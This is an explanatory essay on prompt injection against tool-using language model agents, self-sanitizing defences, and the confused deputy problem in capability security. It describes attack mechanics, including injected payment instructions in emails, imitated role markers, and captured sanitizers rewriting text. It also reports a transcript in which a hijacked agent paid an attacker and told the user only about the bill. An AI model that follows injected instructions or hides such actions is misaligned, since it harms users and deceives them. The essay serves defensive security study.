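# Language Models That Sanitize Their Own Inputs, and the Confused Deputy Problem

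## How untrusted text reaches a model, and what a sanitizer does to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An outsider places text in the model's input that makes the model pursue the outsider's task instead of the user's. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools with a user's or operator's permissions, for example to send email or move money. The name dates from 2022, and no general fix has appeared since. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer called the attack a "frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison's blog series *Prompt injection*, 2025).

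Many proposed defences add a sanitizer, a component that judges, trims or rewrites untrusted text before the acting model reads it. The acting model, which papers often call the backend model, carries out the user's task and calls the tools. The sanitizer is very often a language model too, and sometimes it is the same model as the acting model. This is attractive because a language model can recognise a suspicious request in almost any phrasing and needs no special training to do so. But the sanitizer also has to read the attacker's text, and whatever made the acting model vulnerable may make the sanitizer vulnerable in the same way.

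### A bill, an email and a single string

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December rental car bill in their inbox. The agent calls a tool to fetch the email, which contains an amount, an account number and, further down, a paragraph of instructions from an outsider to send money somewhere else.

Something similar happens in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for testing such attacks, which pairs a request to pay a bill with attacker's goals such as emptying the account. A transcript in a later study, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), shows how a successful attack can go unreported to the user. The agent first sent 0.01 to the attacker's account, with an earlier payee's account number in the subject line. It then paid the bill of 98.70 and mentioned only the bill in its closing message to the user.

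The attack in this example is hard to defend against because it needs the same tool as the user's task. Payment access can be withheld from an agent that only summarises email, but not from one that pays bills. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attacker's.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. The application keeps a history of messages, each with a role: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model) or tool. It turns the history into one string of text and feeds that to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the history, and feeds the whole string to the model again. So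 when the model decides whom to pay, the user's request and the outsider's paragraph in the email are both part of one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for this. Let *s* be the user's instruction, *x* the data, and *s* ∥ *x* the two joined end to end. A model *f* that works properly returns *f*(*s* ∥ *x*) = *y*, the result the user wanted. The attacker replaces *x* with a contaminated version *x*′, and succeeds if *f*(*s* ∥ *x*′) is the result the attacker wanted. Joining the texts does not mark who wrote what, so the model has to infer that from the text itself.

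Role markers in the string are supposed to help the model tell user text from tool output, and models are trained to give tool output less weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely a model's internal activations follow these markers. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the activations. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed real user messages inside tool markers, which is roughly what an injection in an email looks like. On four open-weight models, the classifier still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the messages were user text and at most a 20% probability that they were tool output. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file,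 the success rate rose from 2% for the injections the classifier rated least like user text to 70% for those it rated most like it. The models were fairly small, between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

An attacker can also type an imitation of the markers into the email. The tokenizer, which the defender runs, cuts text into tokens and determines whether the model receives a genuine marker or ordinary characters. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two encodings of identical text. Encoding imitated markers as ordinary characters cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open-weight models. On the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, it cut success by only 8 points, because the model recognised the imitated turn from its wording. A defender can therefore enforce part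 of the boundary, and probably should, but this doesn't stop an email in plain prose that sounds like the user.

### Why escaping works for SQL

Web developers have dealt with a problem that looks similar. If a program pastes a customer's name into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, a customer can enter a "name" that closes the quotation marks around it and starts a new command. Developers prevent this by escaping the name, which means the program marks any quotation characters in it so that the database treats them as part of the name.

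The cure works because SQL's grammar has fixed rules for where quoted data ends, so a programmer can list every character that could end it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that query databases, attributes the difference to SQL's well-defined parser, which makes syntactic remedies sufficient. Parameterised queries go further by sending the command and the customer's name separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the name as a command, whatever it contains.

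English has no such rule. "Pay 98.70 to the account below by Friday" is just data if the user asked for a summary of the inbox, but the agent should act on it if the user asked it to pay the bill. No list of characters or phrases separates the two cases, because they differ in what the user wanted.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instruction and data. The post prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a term adapted from older work on computer security. The argument seems slightly too weak for its conclusion, since training might still produce a distinction that holds up very well in practice. But nothing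 guarantees that distinction in the way a parser guarantees that a quoted string is treated as data.

### Judging, deleting and rewriting

A sanitizer for the bill-paying agent must therefore decide, without a grammar to guide it, what in the email is safe to pass on. Developers may let it return a verdict such as "clean" or "contaminated", delete parts of the email, or write a new text that the acting model reads instead.

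One way to compare these powers is to count the different outputs an attacker could cause in the worst case, where the attacker's text completely controls the sanitizer. A component with *N* possible outputs gives the attacker at most log₂ *N* bits of influence. Costa and colleagues use a similar idea in FIDES, an agent design in which a model without tools reads untrusted text and must answer in a fixed format. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES can allow trusted use of yes-or-no answers and choices from a short list because their influence is bounded, although the published evaluation of FIDES leaves that option off.

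A verdict has two possible values, so it gives the attacker only one bit. This would be very safe if the agent acted on the verdict alone, but an agent paying a bill also needs the amount and the account number. If the verdict is "clean", the acting model therefore reads the whole email, including the injection.

Deletion allows more outputs. In an email of 200 tokens, a sanitizer that can keep or drop each token separately has at most 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs, or 200 bits. If it can remove only one continuous passage, the number falls to 20,101, or about 14 bits. In either case, the sanitizer cannot add or reorder words. But some of the words in the email are the attacker's, so a captured sanitizer could delete the rental company's account number and leave the attacker's. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses deletion, in which a model identifies the passage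 it takes for an injection and ordinary code cuts the matching text.

When a sanitizer rewrites text, the original no longer constrains its output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token text has 100,000²⁰⁰ possible forms, so it can carry about 3,300 bits. The acting model may then read a sentence that appears nowhere in the email and treat it as text that a security component has already cleaned.

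Designers can easily give a sanitizer this power without meaning to. Bhagwatkar and colleagues instruct their Sanitizer only to remove injections from a tool's output, but the model returns a complete new version of that output, and the agent sees nothing else. No step in their procedure compares the new version with the old. They regard the regeneration as a strength because it makes the defence depend less on recognising the surface form of an attack, and they may be right. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is stricter. It requires the output of any model that has read untrusted text to satisfy safety constraints before a model with tools may see it, and a free rewrite satisfies no such constraints.

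These numbers are all upper bounds. A model that faithfully copies an email, leaving out one paragraph, gives the attacker far fewer than 3,300 bits. The upper bound matters once the attacker has learned to steer the sanitizer, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### Where the check takes place

Different parts of a system can judge, delete or rewrite untrusted text. The simplest arrangement leaves the check to the acting model, in the same context it uses for everything else. The developer puts special delimiters around each tool result and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version of this. Here the model can only judge the text, and it doesn't output its judgement separately for a program to act on. The bill, the injection and the instruction to ignore the injection all stay in the string from which the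 model produces its next tool call.

A developer can instead call the same model a second time, with a fresh context that holds the email, a checking instruction and perhaps the user's request. Shi and colleagues note that the guarding model and the acting model may be the same. The separate call has no tools, so an injection that takes control of it cannot move money directly. The attacker controls only the call's output, so it matters a great deal whether that output is a verdict or a page of text.

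If a different instruction-following model does the check, one email has to get past two models with different training. How much protection this adds depends on how far their weaknesses overlap. The structure of the check stays the same, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that the checking instruction and the untrusted data still share one context window, with nothing to isolate one from the other. All the arrangements so far can be called self-sanitization, meaning sanitizing by the acting model itself or by another model that follows instructions and shares its weakness.

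The remaining option is a program that cannot follow instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues used a small classifier from ProtectAI that labels each tool result as an injection or not, and the agent's run stops if it finds one. Such a program makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for wording that it labels harmless. But no wording will make it write an email or recommend a payment, because it can only produce a label. A filter that checks for forbidden phrases is another such program, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

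### Counting successes and errors

To compare sanitizers, researchers need to know how often attacks work and what drawbacks the protection has. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the attacker's task. A false positive is a clean text that the sanitizer treats as contaminated, and a false negative is a contaminated text that it lets through. Researchers usually report false positives as a share of all clean texts and false negatives as a share of all contaminated ones.

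A false negative leads to a successful attack only if the acting model follows the injection. If a sanitizer misses 10% of injections, and the acting model would follow half of all injections if none were filtered out, the attack success rate would be 5%, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be independent in self-sanitization, where the same model does both jobs. If the acting model follows every injection that the sanitizer misses, the rate would be 10%.

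Small percentages can mislead in other ways. Suppose one tool result in a thousand contains an injection, and a sanitizer has false positive and false negative rates of 1% each. Out of 100,000 results, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so about 10 in 11 alarms are false. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent emails. This is one reason Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

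Much of the evidence on these questions comes from the test bed AgentDojo. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Pairing each setting's user tasks with its attacker's goals gives 629 test cases, 144 of them in banking, and later versions have more than 900. After each test, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check, for example, whether money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as referee because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the referee, just as it might hijack a sanitizer.

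The benchmark also records how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, so readers can identify defences that are safe because they block nearly everything. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a ProtectAI classifier in front of GPT-4o, attack success fell from about 58% to 8%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 83% to 41%.

AgentDojo attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues count an attacker's goal as reached if any of four phrasings works, while the classifier figures above come from a single phrasing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found cases in which the injected text overwrites the items and amounts of the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no defence could have saved the task. After repairs to such cases and to some over-strict checks, an undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of user tasks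 under attack instead of 61%. The benchmark's built-in attacks are also fixed texts. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. A low attack success rate against the fixed texts is little evidence of how a sanitizer would fare against adaptive attacks.

False positives may be harder to avoid in ordinary use than on a benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that emphasizes helpful instructions from third parties, which an agent should follow. A bill is one such instruction. A sanitizer that removed every request to pay from the email would stop the attack, but it would also leave the rental company unpaid.

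## The confused deputy, and what capabilities do and do not prevent

David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" adapts a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. A deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source. Authority means everything a program can bring about with its permissions, directly or through other programs. A deputy is confused if someone can get it to use one source's authority for another's purpose. Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy, and some later papers seemed to suggest that they prevent the problem altogether. A formal analysis from 2016 showed that they stop one kind of attack but not others.

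### A compiler with two sources of authority

Hardy describes events from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. When starting the compiler, a user could name a file to receive debugging output. The operating system's protections resembled those of Unix, and a program could write to the files of the user who started it.

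Later, the staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they added code to the compiler that recorded statistics in a file with a hard-coded name, (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary users could not write to files in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The company's billing information was in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then tried to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

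No component had broken its rules. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the staff added the license for a different part of the compiler. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been obvious.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources: the user's command gave it the user's authority, and the license gave it authority over SYSX. The programmers meant it to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using. The operating system therefore granted any request that either source allowed.

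A narrower license would not have solved the problem. The compiler had no reason to access (SYSX)BILL, so a license for (SYSX)STAT alone would have saved the billing information. But a user could then have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination and destroyed the statistics, and the compiler cannot do its job without permission to write that file. Hardy reminds readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too. Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, says in a 2026 mailing-list thread, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, that least privilege solves other problems than this one. It is still worth having because it limits how much damage a confused deputy can do.

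### Checking names and switching hats

The most obvious fix is for the compiler to check the file name before it writes. It could refuse names in other directories, but users often have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX would still be exposed, and someone might have to change the compiler whenever the staff added another.

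All these checks use a file's name to decide whether the user may write to it. The name isn't enough to decide this, because one user may supply it in a proper request and another in an attack. The compiler could instead look up the user's permissions, but Karp objects that it can violate policy or even the law for a deputy to know what a requester may access, and gives the American health privacy act HIPAA as an example.

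Tymshare tried a better fix, a system call to "switch hats" that let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler selected the user's authority for debugging output, a request to open (SYSX)BILL would correctly fail. This worked for the compiler, but some of Tymshare's other applications needed more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files, and it was not obvious how to extend the call to them. The changes spread through the system.

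The rules for opening files were already hard to manage. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen ANDs and ORs. Each new clause that allowed something could make a secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* presents this as a general flaw in access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Close argues that these lists cannot support correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the system loses necessary information when one party's request leads to another's. In Hardy's story, the compiler's request to the operating system doesn't show that the file name came from the user.

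Close finds the same error behind cross-site request forgery, an attack on web applications. A page from a hostile site makes a user's browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank, and the browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the user has logged in. The bank receives a valid request from a customer's browser, and unless its developers have added a further safeguard, its software cannot detect that another site's page prompted the request.

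### Capabilities and ambient authority

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. (The word never refers here to a language model's abilities.) In Hardy's solution, the staff install the compiler with a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the destination. The compiler writes its statistics through the first capability and its debugging output through the second.

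The user cannot pass a capability for the billing file, because the user does not have one. Knowing the text "(SYSX)BILL" does not help, because the compiler no longer accepts text as a file name. The statistics file is safe for the same reason. The operating system does not need a rule about which authority applies, because each request contains exactly one permission, for one file.

Unix programs can use a similar method. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file and works only for programs that were given it. Teaching slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has no permission to write the billing file, a user who names that file gets an error before the compiler is involved.

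Hardy, whose company developed the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special mechanisms. But in some systems that added capabilities to an existing design, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. Hardy concludes that capabilities have to be the foundation of a system.

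*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains more exactly which features of capabilities matter. It distinguishes seven properties of security systems, labelled A to G, and connects two of them with confused deputies.

Property D is the absence of ambient authority, which "Capability Myths Demolished" defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares ambient authority to a door that opens by magic when a worthy person walks up to it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting credentials, and the request either succeeds or fails. The program cannot identify the authority it is using, so it cannot reserve each authority for its proper purpose. With Property D, the program has to choose which authority to use for each request, as a person chooses a key for a locked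 door.

Capabilities help, but Miller and colleagues stress that they do not guarantee safety. Suppose the compiler has one capability for its billing file and receives another from the user. If it tries every capability it holds until one works, the user can name the billing file and the compiler will open it with its own capability. The compiler has to remember what each capability is for, so it must receive each one in a context that makes the purpose clear.

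Property A, "No Designation Without Authority", removes this difficulty because naming a resource always conveys permission to use it. It implies Property D, because every request must name a resource, and naming it also selects the permission to use. The permission also arrives with the request it is meant for. Access control lists can never have Property A, because the list is stored with the resource and refers to users, so users need a separate name for the resource. Miller and colleagues call confused deputies "hopeless" without D and give the best rating to systems with A.

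They claim only that Property A prevents a common type of attack, in which a malicious party names a resource that it should not be able to access. In July 2026, Karp asked in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it can contain one, because a deputy may keep its capabilities in a table and let the client pick one. The client's choice is then a name without a permission, like the file name in Hardy's story. Miller added that the 2003 argument covers only deputies that designate resources solely with capabilities, a restriction too severe for many normal deputies to meet. Miller thinks most normal deputies are still safe, but this argument cannot prove it.

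### A formal definition

None of these arguments defines precisely when a program is free of confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal definition. They use a very small programming language with variables, conditions and loops. Every memory location has an owner, and the owners are ranked. A program consists of regions that run one after another, each with a rank. A region may write to a location only if it ranks at least as high as the location's owner. In their main examples, the deputy has the highest rank and the adversary the lowest, and a "protected" location is one that the adversary may not write to.

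To write to a location, code needs a write reference to it. The language has two versions. The access-control version checks the rank when code tries to write. The capability version checks it earlier, whenever code obtains a write reference, so no region can hold a reference it is not allowed to use. This is how Rajani and colleagues formalise Property A. Both versions stop the adversary from writing directly to protected locations, but the access-control version is strictly more permissive because it lets a region store or pass on a reference the region could not use itself.

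The definition imagines that the deputy's program has a gap, into which the adversary can insert any code. Let *r* be a location that the adversary wants to change. Let *D*(*c*, *r*) be the final value in *r* when the adversary inserts code *c* and the whole program runs to completion. Let *A*(*c*, *r*) be the final value when *c* runs alone at the adversary's rank, from the same starting memory. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every *r*, at least one of two conditions holds:

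1. *D*(*c*, *r*) = *D*(*c*′, *r*) for every other code *c*′ that the adversary might insert.
2. *A*(*c*″, *r*) = *D*(*c*, *r*) for some code *c*″.

In words, for each location, either the adversary cannot change the final value, or the adversary could have written that value directly. There is no attack in the first case, and the adversary doesn't need a deputy in the second.

Under the definition, condition 2 always holds if the deputy's program leaves a location at its starting value, because code that does nothing does the same. An attack therefore has to produce a new value. The definition also considers only runs that finish. A language that halted every program immediately would satisfy it, so it matters how many harmless programs each safeguard stops. Finally, the definition covers only writing, so a deputy would pass even if the adversary tricked it into revealing a secret, as long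 as no protected location changed.

### Four attacks on the deputy

The first example in Rajani and colleagues is a simplified compiler. The caller fills in two locations, `source` and `output`, and the compiler then runs this line at the highest rank:

`location referred to by output := compile(source)`

The adversary puts a reference to a protected file into `output` and some program into `source`. The compiler then overwrites the protected file with the compiled program. Condition 1 fails because a different source program would leave different contents in the file. Condition 2 fails because the adversary cannot write to the file.

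The access-control version permits this attack. The adversary only stores the reference, which is allowed, and the compiler has a high enough rank to write to the file. Rajani and colleagues equate the need to present a reference with Property D, so by their definition this version has no ambient authority, yet it is still vulnerable. This fits Miller and colleagues' warning that Property D alone is not enough. Anyone can form a reference to anything in this version, so a reference works much like a file name.

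In the capability version, the program halts when the adversary's code tries to form the reference. The adversary can put only usable references into `output`, and any file they refer to satisfies condition 2.

The second example is a value attack. Let `p` be a protected location and `q` one that the adversary can write to. The deputy runs a single line:

`p := q`

The final value of `p` is 42 if the adversary writes 42 into `q`, and 41 if it writes 41. The adversary cannot write either number into `p` directly, so both conditions fail, assuming `p` did not already hold the number. Capabilities do not prevent this, because the deputy legitimately holds its reference to `p` and the adversary supplies only a number, which is not subject to the capability check. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could model an SQL injection, with a web server as the deputy.

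In the third example, which they call implicit influence, the adversary does not even supply the value:

`if q then p := 41 else p := 42`

Both numbers are constants in the deputy's own code. The adversary chooses which one the deputy writes to `p` by setting `q` to true or false. This is only one bit of influence, but it lets the adversary affect `p`, which it could not have written itself. The adversary passes no reference to the deputy, so the capability check does not prevent this.

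The initial heap attack uses a privileged reference that is already in memory when the program starts. Suppose `output` in the compiler example contains a reference to a protected file, perhaps left there by a trusted program. If the adversary changes only `source`, the compiler will overwrite the protected file. Rajani and colleagues state that capabilities protect the compiler whatever memory contains at the start. This seems to require that the caller always fills in `output` first, which they assume when describing the service.

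They distinguish these cases by how the location is designated. In the compiler attack, the adversary explicitly designates the location by passing a reference to it. In the others, the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences what the deputy writes there, which they call implicit designation.

Not everyone would call the later examples confused deputy attacks. Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". In the value attack, the deputy's programmer chose `p`, so the attack falls outside this definition. Karp also says that badly sanitized input to privileged scripts is a different problem. Under this narrower definition, the result of Rajani and colleagues does not contradict the traditional claim for capabilities.

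The dispute is partly about how to define "confused deputy", and both sides could accept the underlying facts. Capabilities prevent outsiders from choosing a resource they have no permission to use, but not from influencing what a deputy does with a resource it is supposed to use. The broader definition seems more useful to someone who wants to know whether a protected file is safe, while the narrower one identifies the cases that capabilities prevent.

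### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities prevent all attacks under their broad definition if the program meets two restrictions. The deputy's code must not contain a write reference to any protected location that interests the adversary, and the starting memory must not contain one either. (The restriction on the code does not apply to regions that the developer has deliberately opened to outside influence. The restriction on memory has no such exception.)

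The proof is simple. The restrictions stop a deputy from getting such a reference from its own code or from memory, and the capability check stops it from getting one from the adversary. These are the only possible sources, so no region ever writes to a protected location of interest, the location's value never changes, and condition 1 holds.

But a deputy that can never write to a protected location is of little use. Hardy's compiler, for example, would have to give up its capability for the statistics file and could no longer record statistics. Rajani and colleagues concede that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The theorem is best read as showing how much protection capabilities leave to other safeguards.

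The capability version also stops some harmless programs. Suppose the deputy writes the constant 1 to a protected location and ignores the adversary. The adversary cannot affect the result, but the program still halts if the adversary's code tries to form a reference to that location.

### Tracking where values come from

The remaining attacks work because the deputy's write depends on something the adversary controls. Provenance tracking addresses this by labelling each value with the sources that influenced it and checking the labels before an action. Rajani and colleagues add two forms of it to the access-control version of their language.

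The simpler form is explicit provenance tracking. A constant in the code gets the highest rank as its label. When code reads a location, the label of the result drops to the rank of the location's owner, unless it was already lower. Before a write, the language checks that the labels of both the value and the reference are at least as high as the rank of the target's owner.

In the value attack, the number from `q` has the adversary's low rank and `p` requires a high one, so the write fails. In the compiler attack, the reference from `output` also has a low rank, so the compiler cannot use it to overwrite a protected file. The compiler can still use it to write to the caller's files, because they require only a low rank. The same check stops the attack that uses a reference already in memory, provided that reference was stored somewhere the adversary can write.

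Explicit tracking misses implicit influence. The numbers 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's code, so they carry the highest label even though the adversary chose between them. The theorem for explicit tracking therefore still forbids the deputy's code from containing references to protected locations of interest. It relaxes only the restriction on memory, by allowing such references in locations the adversary can write to. The program in the value attack above contains a forbidden reference, so the theorem does not cover it, although the check does stop the attack.

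Full provenance tracking adds a label for the current position in the program, which the authors call *pc*, for program counter. When a program enters the body of a condition or loop, *pc* drops to the label of the value that the program tested, unless it was already lower. When the program leaves the body, *pc* returns to its earlier level. The check before a write to *r* is then

label of reference ⊓ label of value ⊓ *pc* ≥ rank of *r*'s owner,

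where ⊓ gives the highest rank that is no higher than any of the ranks it combines. In the implicit influence example, testing `q` lowers *pc* to the adversary's rank. The check then fails for both branches, and neither 41 nor 42 reaches `p`.

The following table shows what happens to each attack under the rules of the four systems.

| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
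|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary passes a reference (compiler) | succeeds | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Adversary supplies the value | succeeds | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Adversary decides which branch runs | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
| Adversary exploits a reference already in memory | succeeds | succeeds | blocked | blocked |

Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, without restrictions on the code or memory. They do this by proving a stronger property, a form of non-interference in which neither what the adversary writes nor differences in the low-ranked part of the starting memory can affect the final contents of protected locations.

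*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) points out that the theorem's result holds "unconditionally" only relative to the formal language. In a real system, influence could also travel through channels that the language does not represent, such as timing. An adversary may also stop the deputy by causing a check to fail. This does not count as an attack under the definition, because the program never finishes, but it could matter a great deal to someone waiting for the output.

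Full tracking has to follow every condition and loop, so it takes much more computation than explicit tracking, and both stop some harmless programs. If a manager's program copies a figure from a clerk's file into the manager's own file, with no adversary involved, explicit tracking halts it because the figure has the clerk's lower label. The capability version would let it run. Full tracking also halts a program that only looks at the clerk's file to decide which of two constants to write. These are false positives much like a sanitizer's, except that they follow from fixed rules, so a developer can predict them.

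### Why some influence has to be allowed

A more serious difficulty is that a deputy often exists precisely so that less trusted parties can influence protected data in limited ways. In the version of the compiler story that Rajani and colleagues tell, the compiler charges users according to the program they submit, and it writes the charge itself:

`bill := billing(source)`

The caller controls `source` and cannot write to `bill`. A longer program may cost more to compile, so the caller can change the final value of `bill`, and both conditions of the definition fail. Full tracking would halt the compiler before it recorded the charge. Hardy's statistics file has the same problem, because the compiler counts the language features used in the user's program. Without some exception, the definition classifies the normal operation of both compilers as an attack.

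Rajani and colleagues therefore let the developer mark a region as endorsed. By endorsing, the developer declares data from an untrusted source fit for trusted use. The revised definition applies the two conditions only to stretches of the program that contain no endorsed region. The provenance rules skip the label check inside endorsed regions, but the ordinary check on the region's rank still applies.

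In the full compiler example, the developer endorses only the line that writes the bill, because the caller is meant to influence the charge. The line that writes the compiled program is in an ordinary region, so the definition still counts that write as an attack if the caller passes a reference to the billing file. Endorsement thus distinguishes between two writes to the same file.

Some newer definitions don't draw this distinction clearly. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) says that a confused deputy occurs when a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. This correctly describes the overwriting of (SYSX)BILL. But it also describes the compiler's routine update of (SYSX)STAT, since the user has no privilege to write that file and triggers the update by running the compiler. Read literally, the definition classifies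 every service that does something for its users that they could not do themselves as a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares the user's and the agent's permissions in a similar way, and the same objection seems to apply.

*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) avoids the problem by focusing on who may call a trusted function. The developer declares the level of trust that each function's callers need, and a confused deputy attack occurs when an attacker calls a function from a context below that level. The paper proves that programs that pass its type checker are free of such attacks. But if the declaration admits attackers, their calls are acceptable by definition, whatever the function then does. The declaration plays much the same role as endorsement does in Rajani and colleagues.

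Neither theory shows that the developer's decision was wise. Suppose a caller finds a source program for which `billing` returns a negative amount, so that the company owes the caller money. The compiler would still satisfy the revised definition, because that definition does not restrict what happens inside an endorsed region. The developer needs a separate argument that `billing` returns a reasonable charge for every possible input, including inputs designed to make it fail. Such an argument may be easy to give for a function that counts lines and multiplies by a price, but it is much harder when the endorsed function is a language model that reads an attacker's email and returns a version that the agent will treat as clean.

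## Whether a self-sanitizing model is a confused deputy

The case for calling a self-sanitizing model a confused deputy runs as follows:

1. The sanitizer has permission to endorse text, because the acting model treats whatever the sanitizer passes on as clean.
2. The attacker lacks this permission. An outsider can send the user an email but cannot mark it as clean.
3. The attacker's email influences how the sanitizer uses its permission, because the sanitizer has to read the email.
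4. If the email leads the sanitizer to endorse text that serves the attacker, the sanitizer has used its permission for someone else's purpose, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file.

The first three statements are true of any working sanitizer, because a sanitizer that ignored the email could not sanitize it. So the argument depends on the fourth statement and on how an endorsement that serves the attacker differs from an ordinary mistake.

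The premises say "permission" because the attacker may well have the authority. In *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list thread, Karp explains the difference with a web server. Visitors have no permission to read the home page's file, but the server reads it and shows it to them, so they have the authority to see its contents. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can get an injection past the sanitizer has the authority to endorse text without having the permission. Miller adds that the confused deputy is "one of many forms of excess authority bug", in which someone receives more authority than intended. Even if a sanitizer turns out not to be a confused deputy, the attacker still has excess authority.

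### Judging, deleting and rewriting under the formal definition

Under the definition of Rajani and colleagues, a protected location is safe if the adversary cannot change its final value or could have written that value directly. Let `mail` be the email, which the attacker writes, and `clean` the text that the acting model will trust, which the attacker may not write. A sanitizer that judges the email runs something like this:

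`if judge(mail) then verdict := "clean" else verdict := "contaminated"`

This has the same form as their implicit influence example. Both verdicts are constants in the sanitizer's code, and the email's content determines which one is used. The attacker can change `verdict` from its initial value only through the sanitizer. Both conditions fail, so this is a confused deputy attack under the definition.

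But a perfect judge fails in the same way. It returns "clean" for a harmless email and "contaminated" for an injection, so the sender determines the verdict by choosing which to send. Only a judge that always returned the same verdict would pass.

Deleting and rewriting correspond to the value attack:

`clean := delete(mail)`

`clean := rewrite(mail)`

In both cases the attacker supplies material for a value that ends up in a protected location. Again, this is true even if the sanitizer works perfectly. If it removes an injection and leaves a genuine rental bill, the sender still determines the amount in `clean`, and that amount is why the user wanted the agent to read the email. The definition also treats deleting and rewriting alike, although a captured sanitizer that can rewrite has far more possible outputs, and a single new value is enough for an attack.

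Provenance tracking does not separate good sanitizers from bad ones either. Explicit tracking would block deleting and rewriting but allow the verdict, because the verdict is a constant. Full tracking would block all three, so the agent could make no trusted use of any email. The system works only if the developer declares the sanitizer's region endorsed, and the revised definition does not cover what happens inside an endorsed region. The declaration therefore changes the result from fail to pass for a perfect sanitizer and a useless one alike.

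The definition still helps show how far the exemption extends. If the sanitizer also saved a log to a protected file, that write could stay in an ordinary region, where the definition would apply. Capabilities add little protection for the main output, because the attacker passes no reference.

### When a program may endorse

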